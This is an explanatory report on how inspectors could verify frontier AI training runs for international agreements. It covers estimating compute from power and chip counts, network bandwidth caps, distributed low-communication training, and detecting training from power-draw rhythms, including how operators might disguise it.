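The investor documents were from September, so their figures for the last quarter were projections, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research costs over the years. But the pattern is similar at two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, against just under 10% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, the share drops to about 12%.

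These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Anthropic's more recent figures do not separate final training runs from experiments, the breakdown that matters most here. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

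A 7% share over a year can mean a much larger share at any one time. If OpenAI's final runs had all taken place in the same three months, they would have used about 28% of its compute during those months, assuming steady spending. Developers can also put a final run at one site and do their other work elsewhere, so a company-wide average is only a rough guide to the share in a particular building.

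### Combining the errors

The formula multiplies its inputs, so it's convenient to express each error as a factor. An IT power estimate with an error factor of 1.4 could be 1.4 times too high or too low. The table gives plausible values for a site where an analyst has estimated IT power at 100 MW from the cooling equipment and knows that someone is training a large model, but not which chips they are using.

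| Input | Low | Middle | High | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 71 MW | 100 MW | 140 MW | 1.4 |
| Chip type | H100 | GB300 | Rubin | 1.5 |
| Gain from 8-bit arithmetic | None | 1.4 times | 2 times | 1.4 |
| Utilization of 16-bit peak | 15% | 23% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Share of the site | 25% | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Duration | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days | 2 |

The range for IT power is the accuracy that Epoch AI claims, and the range for utilization comes from Denain and Wu. The ranges for share and duration are judgements. The share range reflects GPT-6 Astra's run, which used about a quarter of the GPUs that Abilene has room for. The duration range reflects run lengths from 22 days for Beam to the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5. A Rubin site could gain up to 4.4 times from 8-bit arithmetic, which is more than the table allows.

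The middle values give about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the inputs were all at their low ends or all at their high ends, this estimate would be wrong by a factor of about 18, but that is very unlikely when the errors are independent. The standard way to combine independent errors is to take the logarithm of each factor, add the squares, take the square root of the sum and undo the logarithm. The combined factor is 3.4, which gives a range from about 4 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each row is an 80% range, this is roughly an 80% range too. An inspector enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP could not tell from this evidence whether the run had exceeded it.

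Share and duration account for nearly two thirds of the combined uncertainty, measured by summing squares. Knowing both exactly would reduce the uncertainty factor from 3.4 to 2.1, with the other four inputs as uncertain as before. Knowing IT power exactly would reduce it only to 3.3. Counting fans more carefully would therefore do little to improve an estimate of a particular run, although it can still matter for comparing sites.

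Converting power to chips is one of the better-tested steps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the 1.9 GW OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 corresponds to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which is 6% less. But for the end of 2024, the spending-based estimate is about a third higher than the power-based one.

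To estimate the largest run the site *could* train, the analyst sets the share to 100% and the duration to the longest run that makes sense, about nine months by Epoch AI's estimate. Share and duration are then no longer sources of error. The middle values for the other inputs give about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range from 4 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27. An inspector who wants to rule out a run of a certain size should use the top of that range.

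### Checking the method against known models

xAI's Grok 4 is a natural test because Epoch AI gives its training compute as 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the Colossus site is well documented. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put the first Colossus at about 200,000 H100s and H200s, about 30,000 GB200s and 300 MW in September 2025. If the whole site had run for 100 days at 23% utilization, it would have done about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which appears very close to Epoch AI's figure.

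Grok 4 came out in July 2025, before that chip count, and Epoch AI says xAI trained it on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. With that many chips, the same method gives only 2 × 10^26 operations.

The published figure is not independent of the cluster either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It bases this on what is known about the resources used for Grok 3, an assumption about how much xAI scaled them up, and xAI statements that Epoch AI calls "often vague". On 100,000 H100s, that would take 102 days. To reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, or 29% of their 8-bit peak. Reaching 57% would be remarkable for a run of this size, and 29% is plausible only if xAI trained mostly in 8 bits and got the full speedup. Otherwise, the run used more chip time than Epoch AI estimates, or fewer FLOP.

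Epoch AI's figure for the electricity Grok 4 needed, 310 GWh, can't confirm the size of the run either, because Epoch AI calculated it from the same H100-hours. A utility's meter readings for the months of the run would have been independent evidence.

Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the total FLOP. It started from an estimate, based partly on satellite images, of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and assumed that training took 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about 185 million H100-hours, or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 23% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed. OpenAI has not published a figure to compare with this estimate.

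An independent check is possible only if a developer publishes its hardware, model size and dataset size. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, with two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and about four to calculate the corrections to the parameters. Reflection AI reports 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam's pretraining.

6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

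An outsider who knew that Beam had 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and assumed 23% utilization, would have estimated 6.0 × 10^24 operations, 1.8 times the actual figure. Counting racks and assuming that every GPU in them took part would have raised the estimate to twice the actual figure, and also using the 8-bit peak would have raised it to four times. Reflection AI's own utilization and productive time give 3.6 × 10^24, but the company calculates utilization from the tokens processed, so the agreement mostly shows that its figures are consistent with each other.

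### Newer models can be smaller

A developer whose sites are growing may still train its next model with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did this with GPT-5, even though its spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. New reinforcement learning methods allowed the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI was short of time and didn't yet know how to apply these methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, so it used them on a smaller model.

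Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute again, and OpenAI has since described Astra's training run as its largest yet. An analyst who followed only OpenAI's data centers in 2025 would have seen steady growth and could easily have concluded that GPT-5 was the company's largest training run.

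## What cluster networks show about training ability

Power and chip counts limit how much arithmetic a site can do, but whether all its chips can train one model together depends on the network between them. Chips with slow links can still answer users' questions, because a small group of chips holding a copy of the model can handle each question alone. Standard training, however, needs thousands of chips to exchange results at every step.

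### What the chips exchange

Developers usually divide a large run in several ways at once. Within a small group, chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and swap partial results many times per step (tensor parallelism). Different groups may hold different layers and pass intermediate results along (pipeline parallelism). At the widest level, each larger group, or pod, holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch (data parallelism). Each pod computes its own gradients, which determine how to change each parameter, and the pods must average them before any pod can update its copy.

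Scher and Thiergart work out this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters that trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. Each gradient takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. At every step, a pod has to send this much data and receive the same amount back:

405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 810 GB

They estimate that a step took 6.2 seconds, so a pod needs about 131 GB/s in each direction for its communication to keep pace with its computation. Network speeds are normally given in bits, and at eight bits to a byte this is about 1 terabit per second (Tb/s).

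If each GPU in the pod has a 400 Gb/s connection, the pod has 51.2 Tb/s of bandwidth in total and finishes the exchange in about an eighth of a second. The table shows the effect of slower connections if the chips wait for each exchange to finish.

| Bandwidth per pod | Time for one exchange | Time per step, relative to an instant exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tb/s | 0.13 seconds | 1.02 times |
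| 1 Tb/s | 6.5 seconds | 2 times |
| 100 Gb/s | 65 seconds | 11 times |
| 10 Gb/s | 11 minutes | 105 times |
| 1 Gb/s | 1.8 hours | 1,050 times |

Developers can avoid some of the delay by sending data while the chips compute. At 1 Tb/s, a perfect overlap would cut the slowdown from twofold to about 5%. At 10 Gb/s it would barely help, because the chips would still be idle 99% of the time.

Serving users takes far less bandwidth than training. In Meta's tests, 16 GPUs running the same model read about 5,000 tokens a second. Scher and Thiergart scale that up to 128 GPUs and allow 17 bits per token, which gives 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training. The serving figure is rough, since larger groups of chips may work more efficiently than groups of 16, but for text no plausible correction would make up the difference.

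### Racks, buildings and fibre

A cluster's fastest links are inside the rack. Nvidia rates those in its GB200 rack at 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU, counting both directions. That is 7.2 Tb/s each way, 18 times the speed of a 400 Gb/s connection to the rest of the building. Outsiders can't inspect these links, but they can look up the bandwidth if they know the rack model. The links are poor evidence of training because serving a model uses them too. At 16 bits per parameter, for example, Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit in the memory of an eight-GPU H100 server, so answering a single question takes more than one server.

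The next layer connects racks across a building. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a GB200 rack has 72 external ports of 400 Gb/s, or 28.8 Tb/s in total. Microsoft's newer Fairwater sites provide 800 Gb/s between GPUs, according to the trade publication Converge Digest.

The shape of a building can suggest this kind of network. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft planned the building's footprint together with the network, to keep the paths between GPUs short. The building has two storeys, which an aerial photograph can show. But operators also build upwards to save land, so a compact building is only a hint. Suppliers and customs offices have records of network switches and optical transceivers (the devices that turn electrical signals into light). A government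 can obtain these records more easily than a private analyst. Seeing how an operator has wired the racks requires a visit.

A building-wide network is also cheap relative to the chips, so operators who have no training run planned may still install one. Suppose 100,000 GPUs have 400 Gb/s connections and two tiers of switches carry all their traffic without a bottleneck. The switches need three times the GPUs' combined bandwidth, because traffic enters the first tier, leaves it and enters the second. That comes to 120,000 Tb/s, or about 2,300 switches of 51.2 Tb/s. At Epoch AI's prices, the switches would cost about $47 million, at $20,000 each, and the racks about $4.2 billion, at $3 million each. Transceivers and cables add to the network's cost, but an operator who may want to train later has little reason to leave it out.

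Data travels between sites through optical fibre, where light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. It covers the roughly 700 miles between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites in under 6 milliseconds, a tiny delay for a training step that lasts seconds. Bandwidth is a bigger problem than delay. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a pair of fibres carries 51.2 Tb/s, so a very fast link needs many pairs and equipment at both ends.

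New fibre routes usually follow highways, need permits, and are visible during construction. Existing routes are much harder to spot. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that the company built some of the fibre for its AI network and repurposed some that it had acquired years earlier. An analyst who finds no new trench between two sites therefore can't conclude that they aren't linked.

Fibre length isn't strong evidence of training ability either. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 new fibre miles across the United States in a year. The industry normally counts each strand separately, so a single 240-strand cable 500 miles long would account for 120,000 fibre miles. The total doesn't show the capacity of any particular route.

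| Layer | Bandwidth | Who can observe it | How well it separates training from serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 7.2 Tb/s per GPU each way (GB200) | People inside; others can infer it from the rack model | Poorly, since serving large models needs it too |
| Across a building | 400 to 800 Gb/s per GPU | Governments with supply records; inspectors | A slow network makes a conventional large run impractical; a fast one shows only ability |
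| Between sites | Depends on the number of fibres and the equipment at each end | Anyone, for new construction; the owner, for old fibre | A very fast dedicated link suggests plans for joint training |
| Traffic between pods | About 131 GB/s for training, 85 KB/s for serving text (Llama) | The operator, or an inspector with a monitor | Very well for conventional training |

Microsoft's sites show why a fast network is weak evidence of what a cluster is currently used for. Converge Digest reports that the company can move pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation between its Fairwater sites as needed. Generating synthetic data is inference, even though the data is used for training. Synchronized training also makes a cluster's power draw rise and fall, but Microsoft smooths these swings with software and on-site energy storage.

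### Training across linked sites

A training run can span more than one site, although analysts often treat a single site as the limit. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart in a test.

Epoch AI then calculated what a much larger distributed run would need. Its scenario has 23 sites along a 4,800 km fibre route in the eastern United States, with a combined 10 GW of power. They train a 72-trillion-parameter model for about 100 days, using roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's estimated total. Each training step lasts about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI wanted exchanging gradients to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second.

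72 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bits = 1,152 Tb

A link of 6,000 Tb/s would send that in about 0.19 seconds. Signal travel time adds 0.024 seconds, for a total of about 0.22 seconds. The link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and need about 120 pairs of fibre. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

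The scenario shows that distance and bandwidth needn't prevent standard, fully synchronous training, but nobody has done a run like it. Each link can fail, and the operator has to coordinate many machines and obtain permits in several states. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer large single sites, and to split training across sites when they can't get enough power in one place. Grid connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process, so companies may often have to split training.

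Microsoft has gone furthest in describing its sites as one machine. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs described "a network of sites supporting that one job". MITSMR Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'* reports that the Atlanta site opened in October 2025 and that Microsoft announced the link to Wisconsin the next month. But the Wisconsin data center officially opened only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Speirs's remark is good evidence of the network's purpose, but much weaker evidence that a large model had trained across both sites by then.

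### Training with less communication

Sites don't need fast private fibre if they communicate less. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains alone for, say, 100 steps. It then sends the total change in its parameters to the others. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model and start again from the updated model. Communicating every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts the traffic 100-fold.

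Copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so their averaged change is less useful than the one they would have reached in step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that a run split across eight groups of chips needs about 1.5 times as many FLOP as a run on one group to get the same result. If that trend held up to 10,000 groups, the run would need about six times as many FLOP, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

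Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), removes the need to wait. It divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step while the chips keep working. A central program on ordinary processors merges the fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready. If one group fails, the others continue.

Reliability may make this method attractive even within one site. In the team's simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time. Standard training did so 58% of the time if it could continue without the failed chips and 27% if it couldn't. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% only with the 27%. The real experiments used about a thousand chips. If operators adopt the method for this reason, a future site might have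 very fast networks within each group but slower ones between groups, which would make it look less like a single training cluster.

| Run | Parameters | Links between groups | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, across four US regions (2026) | 12 billion | 2 to 5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization on such links |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet | 38 minutes of training for every 7 minutes of synchronizing |
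| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Internet | A complete model, with 146-fold compression of the data sent |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | 1 Gb/s | Its developers say that training converges |

DiLoCoX has the largest model in the table, but the evidence for it is weaker. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the developers' claim that their system can pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model. 0G, the company behind DiLoCoX, describes DiLoCoX as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a downloadable model.

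All of these runs are small by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than Grok 4 used. One of the main tests in Google's paper trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Google reports an average benchmark score of 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with standard training. This doesn't rule out the 1.5-fold penalty, because small models' benchmark scores tend to change only slightly when training compute rises by half. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) warned that researchers had done little to check how models trained with DiLoCo perform after fine-tuning. Google's team says its method doesn't hinder later training stages.

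Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the chips only generate attempts at tasks and don't need to communicate with each other. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, home computers receive a new version of the model about every ten minutes, a 9 GB download without compression. Slow links between groups of chips would not hinder most of the training of a model like Reflection AI's Beam, where most of the chip time went to reinforcement learning.

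### When one run uses several sites

An inspector estimating the largest training run a company could do should add up the capacity of all its sites that are linked by dedicated fibre. Ten linked 100 MW sites could support nearly as large a run as one 1 GW site, with a few percent lost to communication.

Network evidence is weaker for small, separate sites. Twenty sites with 6 MW of server power each could together run 100,000 H100s. Extending Epoch AI's figure to twenty groups gives a penalty of about 1.8, so a run that takes 100 days at one site would take about 180. If a step lasts as long as Llama's and the sites exchange a 405-billion-parameter model every 100 steps, each site needs only about 10 Gb/s. A large business can lease a line that fast, and an analyst couldn't tell it from any other leased line.

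Epoch AI doubts that internet-based training projects will reach the frontier this decade, even though their scale has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It doesn't expect them to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* also argues that the open internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training, and that several small data centers with better links are more plausible. These arguments are less reassuring about governments than about volunteers, because a state that wanted to break an agreement could buy the chips itself and put them wherever it liked.

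### Limiting bandwidth in an agreement

Training needs much more bandwidth than serving text, so an agreement could make large training runs impractical while letting chips keep running existing models. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let its verification body restrict bandwidth and delay between chips for this purpose. If the body couldn't be sure enough how an operator was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

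Scher and Thiergart give the most detailed version of a bandwidth cap. Each pod of 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but connect to everything outside at only 1 Mb/s each way. They start from Llama's requirement of 131 GB/s and assume that someone cheating could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. The 1 Mb/s cap, or 125 KB/s, is about 100 times lower still, so the run would take about 100 times as long, but the cap would leave room for the 85 KB/s that serving needs. Inspectors could check the cables with visits and cameras without seeing the operator's code, data or model. Scher and Thiergart call the numbers illustrative.

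The cap would also block the other obvious way to cheat, splitting the model's layers among pods and passing intermediate results between them. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the link would carry only about 12.5 tokens a second, even for a model designed to minimise that traffic. Compressing the results 100-fold would raise that to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

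The most common objection to this cap is that better algorithms could get around it, but the published ones are still far from doing so. Training a model of Llama's size at full speed under the 1 Mb/s cap would require a millionfold reduction in traffic. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) claims a reduction of up to 3,000-fold. Douillard reports 0.84 Gb/s for Decoupled DiLoCo in a simulation across eight data centers, which is 840 times the cap. Smaller models need less traffic, though, so the cap would have to be lowered if better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer parameters.

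The cap can't be set very low without hindering permitted work. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores the fast link every 48 hours or so. Someone cheating could exchange training updates between pods while the fast link is on. By then, the pods would have trained separately for about 28,000 steps, if each step took as long as one of Llama's, compared with the 500 that DiLoCo's developers tested. The copies of the model might have drifted too far apart for averaging to help, and nobody seems to have tested averaging after that many separate steps.

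Faster chips also need more bandwidth to serve users. A pod of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has nearly nine times the 8-bit speed of an H100 pod. If its serving speed rose in proportion, it would need about 750 KB/s, six times the cap. Compressing the tokens could make up the difference, since Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is achievable. Images and video are a bigger problem, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods might have to handle only text, or at least produce only text. Inspectors would also need to settle how many chips may share fast links. This is awkward for systems such as Huawei's supernodes, which join many servers into what works as a single computer. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes, according to Global Times (2026).

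Another objection is that a cap wouldn't stop pods from generating synthetic data for a later training run, which takes little bandwidth. If generating data came to use most of the compute in training, the cap would slow only a small part of the work. The cap would slow reinforcement learning more because the pods need fresh copies of the model. Sending even Pluralis' 9 GB at 1 Mb/s would take 20 hours.

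An operator might also hide a second connection. Scher and Thiergart note that researchers have trained a billion-parameter model over 500 Mb/s links, about the speed of a 5G phone, and propose metal enclosures around each pod to block radio signals. A government that left the agreement could also restore the fast cables quickly. Scher and Thiergart compare this with the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, but add that being able to restore the cables quickly would be useful if large training runs later became safe.

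An alternative to limiting network traffic is to monitor it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps as one of six ways to verify what AI chips are doing. Devices vetted by both sides would record the data moving between chips, and analysts would compare it with the work the operator had declared. Operators could add the taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

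A tap that only counted bytes would be enough to catch conventional training in a cluster that its operator had declared as a text service. Byte counts wouldn't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, so Baker and colleagues also want to analyse the traffic's contents. That would require a secure cluster that both sides trust to handle the recordings without leaking them, and a method for proving from the recorded traffic that the chips ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues list the proof method as an unsolved problem.

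## Telling training from other work by fluctuations in power draw

Synchronized training makes a cluster's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, so a power meter may help to tell training from other work. The meter only has to be attached to a supply cable, whereas a network tap has to be attached to cables that carry the operator's data.

### Why training has a rhythm

In each training step, the chips first compute at close to full power, then exchange gradients and wait for one another at much lower power. They do this in sync, so the whole cluster's power draw falls and rises with each step. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this cycle at around 1 hertz (one cycle per second), with computation taking up 55 to 80% of each cycle.

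Published figures for the size of the drop differ widely. Ko and Zhu assume about 30%, while *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply that smooths the swings, gives 80% for an H100. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 MW at full load, so a 30% drop would be 21 MW and an 80% drop would be 56 MW. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which the interval between swings ranges from one second to tens of seconds.

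Chips that serve users have no common schedule. Each small group handles its own requests, and the software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the groups' power rises and falls at different moments and the fluctuations mostly cancel out. If 10,000 groups fluctuate independently, their combined swing is typically about 100 times that of one group (the square root of 10,000), or 1% of what it would be if they moved in unison.

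### A problem for grid operators

According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the controls that balance supply and demand on the grid work over minutes, which is too slow for swings in power draw that last seconds. These swings also stress transformers and can set off vibrations in rotating machinery. Oscillations can travel far. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation, with one cycle every four seconds, that lasted 18 minutes and was still 50 MW in New England.

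The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. Utility Dive reports that data centers had unexpectedly dropped load or rapidly changed their demand. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", which leave little or no time to respond. In the alert, NERC (2026) said grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, including AI training. *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* (E&E News) reports that NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of the year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator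 in November.

The swings also damage equipment at the data centers. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, and almost all of them said the physical stress was evident. One unnamed source said gas turbines at xAI's Colossus had developed cracks and that the site had added batteries to smooth the swings.

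These accounts matter for verification because they are some of the best public evidence that the rhythm is strong enough to measure outside the building. Operators keep facility-scale recordings private, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the lack of real-world data.

### Three ways of measuring it

Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw. Several groups have since tested detectors at three points in the power supply.

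For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models, both training and running inference, and of 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

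This experiment used a single chip, which exchanges no gradients with other chips, so it did not test the cluster-wide rhythm. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters. The dip probably occurs because memory speed limits that work. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, which suggests that cheaper equipment would be enough.

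*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identifies training from the power, temperature, memory use and other values that Nvidia's GPUs report about themselves, without an external instrument. Rahman and Tajdari logged nine of these values once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight GPUs working together. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else. However, the operator's own software reads these values and could fake them, so the method works only if the hardware protects the readings.

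The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. At a site with 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, it would flag about 300 in every half-minute window. An inspector would have to ignore single alarms and look for persistent ones.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied detection using a power meter for a whole facility, which is the most practical place to put one. They had no facility recordings, so they simulated them with Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own model for inference. One large job took 90% of the computing load, and small background training jobs took the rest. The detector had to decide whether the large job was training or inference.

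The frequency of a real training run's power fluctuations drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or their links get congested. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the frequency drifted by about 0.1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. It detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run.

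The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers a full cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm, so the highs and lows cancel, and detection falls to about a third. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records energy use every 15 minutes or every hour, would miss the rhythm.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
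|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring point | Supply cables of one GPU | Sensors inside the GPUs | Simulated facility meter |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 20 (2 are enough) |
| Main result | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms |
| Detection of the hardest disguise | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 43–87% | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of runs within a day |

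The detector searched for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but some large runs have longer cycles. Scher and Thiergart put Llama 3.1 405B at 6.2 seconds per step, so the detector might have missed a run like Llama's even if nobody had tried to hide it, unless it picked up the cycle's faster overtones. An inspector could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of data at a time.

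### What it costs to hide training

All three groups also tried to disguise training as other work. Detectors caught nearly every disguise they had been trained on but did worse on new ones. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the hardest new disguise cut detection to between 48 and 88%, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that raised detection to at least 98%, but they designed it with this disguise in mind, so it may do less well against others. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

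Rahman and Tajdari's lowest figures, 43 to 87%, come from a round in which the evader could study the detector. Accuracy on the other disguises, when they were unseen, averaged about 95%. When training used several GPUs at once, detection was at least 99.6%. This result is more relevant to frontier models because none of them can be trained on a single chip.

At the simulated facility meter, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. But a large run lasts for weeks, so an inspector can combine weak evidence from many recordings. Over one day, the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the runs it missed would probably have gone undetected however long the test ran. An inspector who ran a one-day test every day at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data would get a false alarm about every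 ten days.

Kimpson and colleagues also measured how much extra compute the disguises needed. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on one A100 GPU, with and without disguise, and compared how much text each version needed to reach the same quality. The disguised runs needed 93 to 267% more. The disguise that was hardest to detect needed 93% more, which fell to 81% after some tuning. With an increase of 81 to 93%, a 100-day run would take 181 to 193 days on the same chips, still within the nine months that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. A government with spare capacity could supply the extra compute. Nobody has measured the increase for a frontier model, and it could be higher or lower.

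### Checking against declared work

A detector that learns from examples of training may miss training disguised in a way that nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded one H200 doing only permitted work, either serving a language model or sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

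The approach depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves some of it out, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which the inspector will notice. If the operator tampers with the recording, the monitor can miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but this does not expose every kind of tampering. Kimpson also used only one small model, with 168 million parameters. A company that serves dozens of models would need a much broader recording, and almost any new model could look suspicious at first.

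### Why a facility meter is not enough

The evidence that a facility meter can tell training from other work still comes from synthetic data. Kimpson and colleagues had no measured power traces to check their model of inference against, and the false-alarm rate depends on that model. They plan to repeat the work on real clusters but do not yet have the hardware.

A regular rhythm also doesn't prove that a model is training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including a scientific program that repeats the same heavy calculation and a power controller that oscillates. Each of their classifiers labeled all five as training at least 97% of the time. On one real A100, the card's own power management produced a rhythm of about 0.3 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. An alarm therefore gives an inspector good reason to ask what a site is running, but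 it doesn't prove a violation.

Batteries could remove this signal. A battery that charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute keeps the load at the meter flat without slowing training. Microsoft already smooths its power swings, and power supplies like the one in *EasyRider* would do so in each rack. Operators have good reasons to do this, so having the equipment is not evidence of cheating. If grid reliability standards push them to smooth their loads, training will become harder to verify.

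If a battery smooths the site's power draw, inspectors could put the meter between the battery and the chips, or meter the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge at the training rhythm. If the smoothing equipment is inside the racks, they would need many meters close to the chips instead of one at the site's supply. Either way, they need the right to install equipment that the operator can't touch. Private analysts who work from satellite images have no such access, and inspectors would have no meter at an undeclared facility.

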